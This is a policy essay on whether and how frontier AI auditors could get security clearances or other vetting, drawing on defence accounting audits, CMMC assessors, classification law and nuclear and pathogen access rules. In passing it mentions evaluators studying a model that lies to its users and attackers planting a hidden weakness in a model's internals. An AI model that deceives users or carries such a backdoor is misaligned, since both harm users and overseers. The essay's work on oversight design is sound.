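An engineer at an AI developer knows one company's secrets, but an evaluator in Virginia might test models for five competing developers. An employee who worked on all of those models could expose the secrets of all five companies.

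Suppose five developers each hire a separate audit firm with ten staff. Fifty auditors then each know one company's secrets. Or suppose one firm with ten staff audits all five developers, and every auditor sees all five companies' secrets. If each auditor has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking, the expected number of exposed companies is 0.005 in both cases. A leak is less likely with the single firm, about one in 1,000 instead of one in 200, but it would expose all five companies.

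The risk per auditor would probably be higher at the shared firm. A foreign government that wanted the secrets of all five developers would need to recruit five people at the separate firms but only one at the shared firm, so it could afford to offer that person much more. Access can also build up over a career. Martin moved between employers and agencies for over two decades, and Reuters reported that authorities accused him of stealing from several agencies, including the NSA and the CIA.

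A clearance is also poorly suited to the danger developers may fear most, that their secrets will reach a competitor. Adjudicators worry about Grace's parents in Chengdu, but they would have little reason to worry if she wanted a job at another American AI company, even though that company might benefit greatly from what she had learned about its rivals. She wouldn't need to copy any files. Of the 62 offenders in Herbig's study who had no clearance when they began, ten relied on their memory of classified information. A contract that made Grace wait a year before joining a developer would address this risk more directly than investigating her relatives.

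The evaluator could also apply need-to-know within its own office. If it divided ten auditors into five pairs and assigned each pair to a different developer, no auditor could expose more than one company, and the expected number of exposed companies would fall from 0.005 to 0.001. The quality of its work would suffer, because nobody could compare two developers' models in detail and notice a shared weakness.

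The pairs would still share computers, and an administrator has to run those computers. Snowden was a systems administrator and had access to far more files than he needed for his job. Unless the evaluator restricts what its administrator can open, that person could reach all five companies' secrets without auditing any of the companies.

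## Private auditors who already work under government vetting

Two groups of private auditors already work under government vetting, and both see the secrets of more than one client. Accounting firms audit defence and intelligence agencies, and their staff need clearances because the records are classified. Cybersecurity assessors check how well defence contractors protect information. The government vets these assessors even though most of that information is unclassified, so their position is closer to an AI auditor's.

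### Accounting firms and classified books

The Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, as amended, requires large federal agencies to have their accounts audited every year. Each agency's inspector general, who is independent of its managers, either does the audit or chooses an outside accounting firm, so the managers who prepared the accounts don't pick their auditor. When a firm does the audit, it gives the opinion on the accounts, and the inspector general's staff supervise its work. In January 2025, for example, the DoD Inspector General (2025) announced plans to oversee one of the required audits, of an Air Force fund.

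The firm is a contractor under the NISPOM, so it and its staff go through the same clearance procedures as the evaluator in Virginia. But the firm has less trouble finding a sponsor, because the agency needs an audit that involves classified records and so has an obvious reason to request the clearance.

Need-to-know still applies to auditors who hold clearances. An accountant checking a $40 million payment for a satellite part needs the contract, the invoice and proof that the part arrived, but she doesn't need to know what the satellite photographs. If the agency won't show her the contract, she can't confirm that the $40 million bought anything, whatever her clearance level.

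In the best-known case of an audit failing for lack of access, Congress's own auditors stopped auditing the CIA in 1962 because the agency would not show them enough to do the job properly. Clearances could not have solved that problem, because the CIA was refusing access to its records. There are few public cases of accounting firms in the same position. Such refusals may be rare, or the details may be classified.

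### Published accounts that hide secret spending

An audited agency also has to publish its accounts, and an unexplained billion dollars in them could expose a secret program. The Defense Department and others worried that a rigorous audit would reveal such programs, according to *Financial Accounts May Be “Modified” to Shield Classified Programs*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that campaigned against excessive secrecy. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes the accounting rules for federal agencies, responded on 4 October 2018 with a standard called SFFAS 56.

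FASAB's *SFFAS 56* (2020) permits three kinds of change. Suppose a department spends $10 billion, including $1 billion on a secret satellite.

- The department can list the $1 billion under something else, such as building maintenance. Its total is still $10 billion.
- It can move the office that runs the satellite into another department's accounts. It then reports $9 billion, and the other department reports $1 billion more than it spent.
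- It can make other changes that FASAB allows in separate "interpretations" of the standard, even if they alter the department's totals.

According to FASAB's *Classified Activities*, one of these interpretations is classified and available only to people with the right clearance and a need-to-know. The board's public handbook summarizes *Interpretation of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 8*.

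Before adopting the standard, the board held two classified reading sessions for agency stakeholders with clearances, according to Government Executive's *Accounting Board Sides with Secrecy Hawks on Classified Defense Spending* (2018). Critics outside government had to comment without that access. Some objected in particular to moving whole offices between departments' accounts, because this can change the totals.

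FAS's *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* (2018) notes that agencies must keep separate, accurate and complete accounts that auditors can check in a classified setting. This is the main safeguard, because the standards allow some lines in the published accounts to be false, and an accounting firm can still truthfully say that those accounts follow the standards. A reader has to trust that someone with a clearance checked the real figures.

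### Security checks on defence contractors

The Defense Department also shares a lot of *controlled unclassified information* (CUI) with its suppliers. CUI is unclassified information that law or government policy requires agencies to protect, such as some engineering drawings. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the department relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses. Contractors that hold CUI must meet 110 security requirements, but in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they did not do so consistently. The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check compliance. Its rules are now in part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

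CMMC has three levels:

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information that is not for public release | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company itself or, for more sensitive CUI, a private assessment firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI for the most critical programs | The same 110 and 24 more | A government team, every three years |

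A contractor that needs a private assessment hires and pays an assessment firm. In 2021 the department estimated that assessments would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The assessment firm pays application and activation fees to The Cyber AB, the non-profit that authorises it. The Cyber AB works for the department under a "no-cost" contract, so the government pays neither The Cyber AB nor the firms that inspect contractors nationwide.

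### How assessors qualify

An assessment firm must meet 12 requirements, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025). Some are ordinary business conditions, such as insurance and a process for appeals. The firm itself must also pass the 110-point assessment, conducted by government assessors.

Several checks concern loyalty and honesty. The firm goes through a review for foreign ownership, control or influence, and files the same SF 328 as a company seeking a facility clearance. The Cyber AB uses a business credit report to check that the firm is American-owned and can pay its debts. The department's CMMC office then looks into the people behind the firm, using a company whose AI software searches watchlists, news reports and other records for links to foreign adversaries, financial crime or cybersecurity fraud.

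The firm's assessors need a Tier 3 background investigation, the same kind that Grace needs for her Secret clearance. But under part 170, a favourable result doesn't give an assessor a clearance, and nobody has to show that the assessor's job involves classified information. Unlike the ordinary clearance rules, part 170 also allows an equivalent check for people who aren't eligible for a Tier 3 investigation.

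Assessors must also take courses and exams, first to become certified professionals and then again to become certified assessors. A lead assessor needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit.

The Cyber AB's code of conduct requires firms to avoid actual and apparent conflicts of interest and to keep customers' information confidential. A firm that breaks the code can lose its authorisation. Part 170 also bars people from assessing a company they recently helped prepare for assessment. This rule matters because certified professionals sell advice to contractors and also take part in assessments.

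None of this removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which is that a contractor that wants a certificate chooses the firm that decides whether to issue it. A firm known for denying certificates could expect fewer customers when certificates come up for renewal three years later.

### Missing papers and email addresses

The DoD Inspector General looked at 11 of the 48 assessment firms that The Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of them, and it had not verified that the quality control leads at four of them were certified.

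The Cyber AB had also failed to check properly that each of the 11 firms employed the qualified people it claimed to have. When a firm listed an assessor as staff, The Cyber AB asked for the person's work email address and accepted them as an employee if the address matched the company's usual format. Someone who had left the company might still have had a working address.

The inspector general's staff also watched government assessors test three firms that were applying for authorisation. The staff concluded that two should have failed, because neither fully met a requirement to disable inactive accounts. One of these firms had only two employees, and the assessors had reasoned that it was unlikely to need to disable either account.

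The inspector general did not choose the 11 firms at random, so the results may not apply to the other firms. Missing paperwork also doesn't show that anyone carried out a bad assessment. But all 11 firms met the requirements on background checks and foreign influence. The failures were in the paperwork and in checking whether the firms had qualified staff. For an AI auditor, too, it may be easier to establish who owns the firm than whether its staff can do the work.

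The department had no quality assurance process of its own to catch these mistakes. It planned to rely on an international standard for accreditation bodies, which The Cyber AB has to meet. The inspector general did not think that was enough. When the audit came out in January 2025, five of its ten recommendations were unresolved.

### Too few assessors

According to GAO, The Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment firms by December 2025, nearly twice as many as in September 2023. Another 14 had passed their own security assessment and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting to be assessed. Of the 633 certified assessors, 290 were qualified to lead a team.

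GAO doesn't estimate how many companies would need a private assessment. GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC*, on a site that lists events for government contractors, gives a figure of up to 70,000. If 70,000 companies each needed an assessment every three years, the 92 firms would have to do about 23,300 a year, or about 250 each, which is roughly one every working day. If every assessment needed a lead assessor, each of the 290 lead assessors would have to lead about 80 a year.

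These figures are for the full system, which the department planned to introduce over three years. Even so, experts cited in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the Pentagon needed thousands of assessors and had only about 100. Background checks contributed to the delay, and GovEvents reported that work was under way to speed them up.

Department officials had no documented plan for a shortage. They told GAO that a shortage was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that too many could defeat the program's purpose.

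### The November 2026 deadline

Self-assessment became a condition of some defence contracts on 10 November 2025. Assessment by private auditors was due to follow a year later, in "Phase II" of the program, but on 13 July 2026 the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) suspended Phase II and began a review.

The Pentagon gave cost as its main reason for pausing the cyber audit rule. Small suppliers had told Reuters that compliance costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for audits were making them reconsider defence work, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs".

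MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited Small Business Administration cost estimates of $593,800 for a small business that needs a private assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The two groups may differ in other ways, but on these figures dropping the private assessor would save only about a third of the cost. Most of the money goes on securing the company's systems, which the company has to do anyway.

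Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, reports that in July officials told contracting staff to remove requirements for private assessments and Level 3 government assessments from existing contracts as well as new solicitations. A memo of 3 September formalized the suspension. A few days later, Davies said that more than half of the respondents to the department's request for comments wanted to pause the program and reform it to some degree. She also said that a certificate shows only that a company complied on a particular day and doesn't make the company secure.

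In its response to the department, The Cyber AB disagreed that the program was bureaucratic, calling its private, market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy". It did support changes to reduce costs and duplicated paperwork. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in keeping private assessments.

By late October the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase II was still on hold when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Lyndon Lattie, who heads a five-person company, said he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. He said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI was the best way to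 reduce the number of companies facing such costs. Another witness, Allison Giddens, said suppliers can't just share less because an engineering drawing often makes no sense without the sensitive details.

For now the government relies mostly on contractors' own reports, with some government-led assessments. A contractor that lies can be sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. On 3 November the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which it had accused of failing to meet security requirements and submitting inaccurate assessments. According to The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the allegations did not depend on any particular breach. They went back to January 2018, so it can take years for the threat of a lawsuit to improve security.

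Some contractors still want private assessments. In a survey last summer, 78.2 percent of respondents said they were continuing towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate from a private assessor, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. The assessment firm Redspin ran the survey, and contractors that care about certification were probably more likely to answer it. But the results suggest that large customers can sustain a market for audits after the government stops requiring them.

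### Government auditors on the premises

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) checks what contractors charge the government. Its auditors are federal employees, and at some of the largest contractors they work permanently on site. There they can follow a contract as it proceeds and ask for records when a question comes up, whereas an accounting firm usually returns once a year and a CMMC assessor every three years.

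| | Accounting firm at an agency | CMMC assessment firm | DCAA resident auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | The agency's accounts | The contractor's protection of CUI | The contractor's costs and charges |
| Who chooses the auditor | The inspector general | The contractor | The government |
| Who pays | The government | The contractor | The government |
| Vetting | A clearance that matches the records | A Tier 3 investigation, without a clearance | Federal employee vetting, with a clearance if the work needs one |

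A government salary does not guarantee independence. In 2008 congressional investigators found that contractor officials and Pentagon contracting staff had improperly influenced some DCAA audits. The auditors worked for the Pentagon, which wanted its contracts to go ahead. CAISI could face similar pressure if the White House wanted a model released quickly.

The department is now moving some of this work to private firms. A memo of 14 September 2026 directs it to accept a registered accounting firm's certification of a contractor's business systems instead of conducting a separate government review, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026). The memo came 11 days after the order to remove private cybersecurity assessments from contracts. The department doesn't seem to have decided whether private auditors save money or waste it. Accounting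 firms have the advantage over CMMC assessors that plenty of them already exist.

### What AI auditing could borrow

The most useful part of CMMC to copy is its background check, which does not lead to a clearance. A Tier 3 investigation of auditors would give developers some assurance without treating the work as classified. If the rules also allowed an equivalent check, as part 170 does, the Virginia evaluator's eight foreign engineers might be able to take part. The government would need legal authority to apply these checks outside defence contracting.

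Companies choose and pay their own CMMC assessors. This would be a poor model for frontier AI, because a developer could look for a lenient auditor. An official such as an inspector general could choose the auditor instead, even if the developer still paid. The auditor would then have less reason to worry that a critical report would lose it the next job, but it would have to worry about pleasing the official.

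CMMC also requires assessors to meet the security standard they apply to others. This makes sense for an evaluator that keeps a copy of a model's weights, since a thief could target whichever organization had weaker security. But it could be expensive, as Lattie's quote of nearly $200,000 was for protecting much less valuable information at a company of five. A small evaluator could avoid most of this expense by testing at the developer's office, as DCAA's resident auditors do. Working on site would also suit the pace of AI development, since several generations of models could appear before a three-year certificate expired. However, the auditors would depend on the developer for their computers and much of what they saw.

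CMMC's checklist would be harder to transfer to frontier AI. An assessor can check a company's settings to see whether it disables inactive accounts, although even government assessors got this wrong in two of the three tests that the inspector general watched. No comparable list of 110 items can establish that a model won't help someone attack a power grid. Evaluators have to design new tests as models change, and a model that fails a test might later succeed with better instructions. Exams for AI auditors could cover basic competence, but they would only weakly predict who is good at finding dangerous capabilities.

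SFFAS 56 is useful mainly as a model for separating public and classified accounts. An evaluator could likewise give cleared officials a full report on a hacking test and publish a shorter one. But the evaluator should not copy the standard's permission to publish false figures. If a model succeeded in 40 percent of hacking attempts and the public report listed 5 percent, readers would be misled about the model's hacking ability. Marking the figure "withheld" would give readers less information, but they could still trust the rest of the report.

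## Whether frontier AI auditors could be cleared, and by what route

A security clearance would give a frontier AI auditor access to only some of the secret information it needs. The rest belongs to the developer or comes from the auditor's own tests, and the clearance system doesn't govern who sees it.

| Kind of secret | Examples | Who controls access | What a clearance does |
|---|---|---|---|
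| Classified government information | Intelligence about hackers who want to steal a model, nuclear weapons data, questions in a classified test | The government | Makes the auditor eligible, if the work requires the information |
| Company secrets | Weights, source code, security plans | The developer | Nothing in law, though the developer may find it reassuring |
| Dangerous findings | A reliable way to make a model help with a bioweapon | Whoever made the finding, subject to their contracts | Nothing, unless the government has classified the finding |

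Suppose a developer asks the evaluator in Virginia whether a foreign hacking group could steal its weights. The evaluator needs the developer's security plan and would also like to know what US intelligence agencies have learned about the group. It might also find a way into the developer's network that would be dangerous to publish. If Grace had her Secret clearance, an agency could show her the intelligence, but the developer could still refuse to show her the plan. The developer could give the plan to the evaluator's British research director now, because the clearance rules don't cover the plan.

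Developers have reason to be careful even with partial access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its log-probabilities, which show how much probability it assigned to each possible next word.

### When the government can classify private work

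Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The subject must also be on the order's list, which includes weapons of mass destruction and weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. A private evaluator might get a private company's model to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. That subject is on the list, but the government can't classify the explanation if it doesn't own or control it.

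Whether a result can be classified depends partly on who ordered the test. Suppose an evaluator runs the same hacking test on the same model twice, once for the developer and once for CAISI, and the model succeeds in 40 percent of attempts both times. An official could classify CAISI's result, but the developer's result would stay unclassified and the developer could publish it.

The order also covers contractors who produce information they think should be classified. They must protect it as if it already were and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An evaluator under contract to CAISI would follow this procedure. One working only for a developer would have to rely on whatever its contract said about dangerous findings.

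Nuclear information is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data includes all data on designing, manufacturing or using nuclear weapons, producing nuclear material, or using that material to generate energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. No official has to mark the data first, and the definition doesn't depend on who produced it, so people call such data "born secret".

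In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had not used classified documents. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether it could stop a private author from publishing in this way.

A frontier model could in principle produce Restricted Data by combining published facts into a workable nuclear weapon design. The evaluator would then hold that data without a clearance or an approved safe, and might have no one who could tell whether the design would work.

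### Where AI testing already involves classified information

Executive Order 14409 set up the classified benchmark for hacking skill. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government choose together.

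The order gives outside auditors no role and doesn't mention clearing them, but it lets officials share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The evaluator could argue that it qualifies as a researcher, but it would still need a clearance to read anything classified.

The White House finalised the voluntary framework by the beginning of August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CBS calls the framework confidential, which doesn't necessarily mean that officials have classified it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say which companies took part, so outsiders can't check a review and may not know that it happened. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model.

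CAISI does its classified testing under separate agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Evaluators from across the government can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations and that developers also supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards. A private evaluator would probably have to join this work as a government contractor.

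The government can help an AI developer without clearing all of its staff. For example, since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic to test whether Claude models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The agency also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company could use in its ordinary offices. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that detects suspicious conversations about nuclear weapons.

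### A contract with CAISI or the NSA

The simplest way to clear an AI auditor is to give it a government contract that requires access to classified information. The law already allows this, with the contracting agency as sponsor. A limited determination would be enough for a single test.

A contract with CAISI might not give the evaluator access to the benchmark, however. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, while Commerce, CAISI's parent department, has only a consulting role. The NSA could therefore refuse to show the benchmark to CAISI's contractor if it saw no need-to-know. A contract with the NSA itself would make access easier, but the evaluator would be working for the agency whose judgement it was checking.

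The evaluator would also need access to the developer's model. Executive Order 14409 provides for access by "the Federal Government", with limits on how officials may use and disclose what they learn. A developer that trusts NSA staff with an unreleased model might object to a contractor that also tests its competitors' models. CAISI or the NSA would need the developer's agreement before sending in the evaluator.

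The government could instead use organisations that already have clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These centers, some of which are run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, do long-term research for government sponsors. According to the proposal, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside checks for mistakes.

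The research centers have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. Using them would be much quicker than clearing the evaluator in Virginia from scratch. But cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and the centers would depend on the government for most of their income. The proposal would add another technical opinion but still leave out the independent groups that audit AI companies today.

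### The critical infrastructure program

Section 117.22 of the NISPOM covers Homeland Security's scheme for sharing classified cyber threat information with critical infrastructure companies. The scheme looks promising for AI because it doesn't require an ordinary defence contract. The federal list of critical sectors includes information technology, so a large AI developer might persuade Homeland Security that its data centres qualify.

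The Virginia evaluator would find it harder to qualify, because it owns no infrastructure and operates only its own office computers. Even if Homeland Security admitted it, it would receive warnings about cyber threats, not the NSA's benchmark.

This program is more useful for protecting the developer than for auditing it. Suppose Homeland Security tells the developer's security chief that a foreign group is bribing data centre technicians, and she tightens the checks on technicians. The evaluator sees the new checks but not the warning, so it can confirm that the checks work as described without knowing whether they address the threat.

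### Energy Department clearances

The clearest case for using cleared people is testing whether a model can help design nuclear weapons. To tell whether a model's design would work, someone may have to compare it with real weapons data, and the Atomic Energy Act bars the government from sharing that data with people it hasn't cleared. The Energy Department usually gives Q and L clearances to its own employees and contractors, so the evaluator would need a contract with the department or one of its contractors.

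The department can also issue an access permit to a private company that needs Restricted Data for its business, but only for data on civilian uses of nuclear energy. Such a permit wouldn't give an AI evaluator access to nuclear weapon designs.

Most of the evaluator's staff could do without Q clearances if government scientists graded the model's answers. The staff could write questions from public sources, run them on the model, and send the answers to a national laboratory. The laboratory should not return a mark for each answer, because marking an answer correct could confirm a nuclear secret. It could instead return one overall score, or tell the developer only that the model needs stronger safeguards. The evaluator would learn less about why the model failed, but fewer people would see the secrets.

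This route covers only nuclear information, so the evaluator would need another one for the hacking benchmark.

### Vetting without a clearance

Most people who work unescorted in American nuclear power plants don't need a security clearance, but they are vetted because they could do harm without seeing classified documents. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, the plant's operator checks their identity, work history, credit and character. Workers also take drug and alcohol tests and have a psychological assessment, and the FBI checks their fingerprints against criminal records. The operator then decides whether to let them in, and their colleagues must report worrying behaviour.

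Nuclear plants share vetting information, so a contractor who services several of them doesn't have to be vetted from scratch at each one. An AI auditor who works for five developers could benefit from a similar arrangement.

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens use a narrower check. The laboratory registers with the government and submits the names of people who need access. The FBI checks each person for a fixed set of problems, including serious criminal convictions, current unlawful drug use and a dishonourable discharge. Health or agriculture officials can then approve access for up to three years. For some of the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory must also assess whether each person is suitable and continue to monitor them.

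The pathogen check would suit the evaluator's international staff much better than a clearance. Its British director would be eligible, as would any of its eight foreign engineers who didn't come from a country on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. Grace wouldn't have to explain her weekly calls to Chengdu, but officials might still ask when she last used cannabis.

The government already runs background checks on people who assess defence contractors' cybersecurity, even though that work is unclassified. No comparable program covers AI auditors. Private employers generally can't order an FBI fingerprint check unless a law authorises it, so a full equivalent of the vetting systems for nuclear or pathogen work would need legislation.

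In the meantime, developers can use commercial background checks or do their own vetting. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets cybersecurity researchers before giving them more permissive models. An evaluator should not try to reassure developers by hiring only citizens, because federal law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents for not being citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

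These lighter checks can exclude someone with a relevant criminal record but, like full clearances, will miss most people who decide to steal something later. A developer may therefore gain more from limiting what an auditor can take away than from stricter vetting.

### Controlled access on the developer's premises

A developer can show auditors its secrets without government approval if it controls their access. Charnock and colleagues list methods that other industries use, including on-site reading rooms, escorts, staff screening and accounts that expire automatically. Auditors can also study a model through an interface that shows some of its internal activity without letting them copy its weights.

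The evaluator's team might spend two weeks at the developer's office. It could read the security plan in a locked room and run tests on the developer's computers, which would record every command. The contract would set out what the team could take away and publish. Team members of any nationality could take part, and the evaluator would not need a sponsor.

These controls also deal with accidents and stolen passwords, which a clearance doesn't prevent. In a report published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel and colleagues set out security measures for seven kinds of risk. The measures for two of them, model theft and the use of a model to cause harm, include vetting people. For the other risks, they recommend measures such as limiting what each account can do, removing old accounts and agreeing how to report mistakes.

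In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequate restrictions. Someone then published the whole model, including its weights, on a file-sharing network. A reading room with no way to copy the weights could have prevented that leak, whether or not the researchers had clearances.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest form of access, because an attacker could plant a hidden weakness that would affect everyone who later used the model. An auditor can often avoid this risk by working on a separate copy that the developer deletes after the test.

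A serious weakness of controlled access is that the developer can refuse it or make it too limited to be useful. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Escorts and secure rooms also take up the developer's staff time. And the developer can't show an uncleared auditor classified intelligence, even if its own security chief is allowed to read it.

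### A new statute

Congress would probably have to pass a law to require every frontier developer to admit vetted auditors. Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary cooperation, and its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release. A president could change the order, but an executive order might not be enough to make private companies share their secrets with private auditors.

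Nuclear regulation offers a useful precedent. A plant's detailed security arrangements are usually unclassified, but they would be valuable to a thief. Congress protected this material in the Atomic Energy Act under the name *Safeguards Information*. People generally need a background check and a need-to-know to see it, but they don't need a clearance.

A similar law for AI could protect model weights, security plans and the most dangerous test results. It could authorise fingerprint checks, open the work to foreign citizens who passed them, and give rejected auditors a right to appeal. It should define the protected material narrowly, because a broad definition could stop auditors from warning the public about a dangerous model. A ban on publishing an auditor's privately funded findings would also raise free speech questions like those in the *Progressive* case.

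States could set their own requirements. In November 2026 an expert panel advised California to license AI auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). But a California licence could not give anyone access to federal secrets.

### The case for cleared public evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) explicitly recommends clearances for anyone doing tests that involve the internals of a highly capable model. It also recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, alongside government-appointed specialists. Private auditors could handle most of the other work under public supervision, including reviews of company governance and standard tests that use only a model's answers.

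Stein and colleagues argue that an auditor who depends on the developer for work has a reason to be lenient, and that a mistake could endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Audit results can also show criminals how to misuse the model. Government bodies can be independent and have the legal authority to demand what they need. Public bodies already do much of the checking in aviation and nuclear security, where similar concerns arise.

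The evidence for this comes from nine auditing systems in other industries. Stein and colleagues score each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as the severity of its risks, the sensitivity of its information and the cost of checking. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants scores 2.66 on average and cybersecurity at defence contractors scores 1.86. Advanced AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86, a range that includes both, so it might need government testing like that at nuclear plants or private assessors like those defence contractors use. The study describes who does the audits but doesn't measure whether they work.

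The argument for requiring clearances is more convincing for tests that use classified information than for all white-box work. An evaluator studying why a model lies to its users may need to see its activations, but doesn't need intelligence reports or weapons data. Requiring a clearance for that work would exclude most foreign researchers, when the developer could protect its secrets by having evaluators work in a controlled room.

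The government would also need many more staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a country the size of the United States could need hundreds of people, with up to a dozen collecting evidence on a single threat. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including equipment and office space, that budget would pay for 40 people. At a dozen people per threat, they could investigate three threats in one model, leaving four people to run the office.

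*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would put independent examiners inside AI companies, drawing on the federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The argument is that an examiner who is there every day can see a decision as the company makes it, while an outside researcher may arrive after something has gone wrong. The framework compares these examiners to Defense Department staff who work inside contractors' factories.

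The framework's three main elements are a common hazard scale, independent examiners and legal accountability, and do not include clearances. Federal examiners could get clearances through their own agency if they needed them, so the government wouldn't have to clear a separate audit firm.

The framework would have defence, intelligence, health and science agencies write the hazard scale together and publish it within six months. A published scale would let uncleared auditors check a model against the same rules that government examiners use. The scale might still draw on classified evidence, but an auditor would not need a clearance to know which safeguards the developer had to install.

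### The case for private auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that private organisations should do the auditing because governments may lack the technical expertise or move too slowly. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and specialists hired to break into their systems. A good private auditor could examine the whole developer, including how managers make safety decisions and how staff use models that the public never sees.

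Their proposal has four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence a reader can place in an audit:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- Level 2 gives auditors more private information and relies less on the company's word. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

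Brundage and colleagues recommend strict nondisclosure agreements and on-site access for the most sensitive material, along with rules on conflicts of interest. They also want a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They do not call for government clearances in any of their eight design principles or eight recommended next steps.

This approach fits most of an AI audit. A clearance would not help an auditor investigate whether a chatbot is addictive or whether managers ignored a safety warning. It also wouldn't get an auditor to Level 4, which requires better ways to verify what the company has shown. But private access agreements can't give an auditor access to the NSA's benchmark, so the auditor would have to leave out that evidence or use cleared partners. The long list of contributors includes staff of METR and Apollo Research,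 which evaluate AI models and could gain work from the proposal.

Hurel and colleagues propose a framework for making private access safer. Their main argument is that developers withhold access because they can't judge the risks, so agreed security measures could persuade them to share more. Google supported the project, and 39 experts contributed, including people from AI developers and evaluation groups, so the framework reflects developers' practical concerns. However, its severity ratings are based largely on expert opinion and still need testing against real incidents.

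The framework recommends "security screening of personnel" and suggests that developers vary access according to an evaluator's "clearance or scope of evaluation". It doesn't require the clearance to come from a government, so a developer could use a commercial background check and its own access levels. Developers would be more willing to do this if several of them accepted the same check, since repeating it for every audit would slow everyone down.

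Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require outside audits. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review large developers and their models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to the department, which could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation.

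This approach is attractive because developers could no longer refuse outside review, while a judge would protect them from an official who overreacted. An evaluator could also raise an alarm without first getting a clearance. Baker Botts describes registration with Commerce but no clearance requirement. Anthropic would be subject to these audits, so Congress should look carefully at how the final text defines a qualified evaluator and what access the developer must provide.

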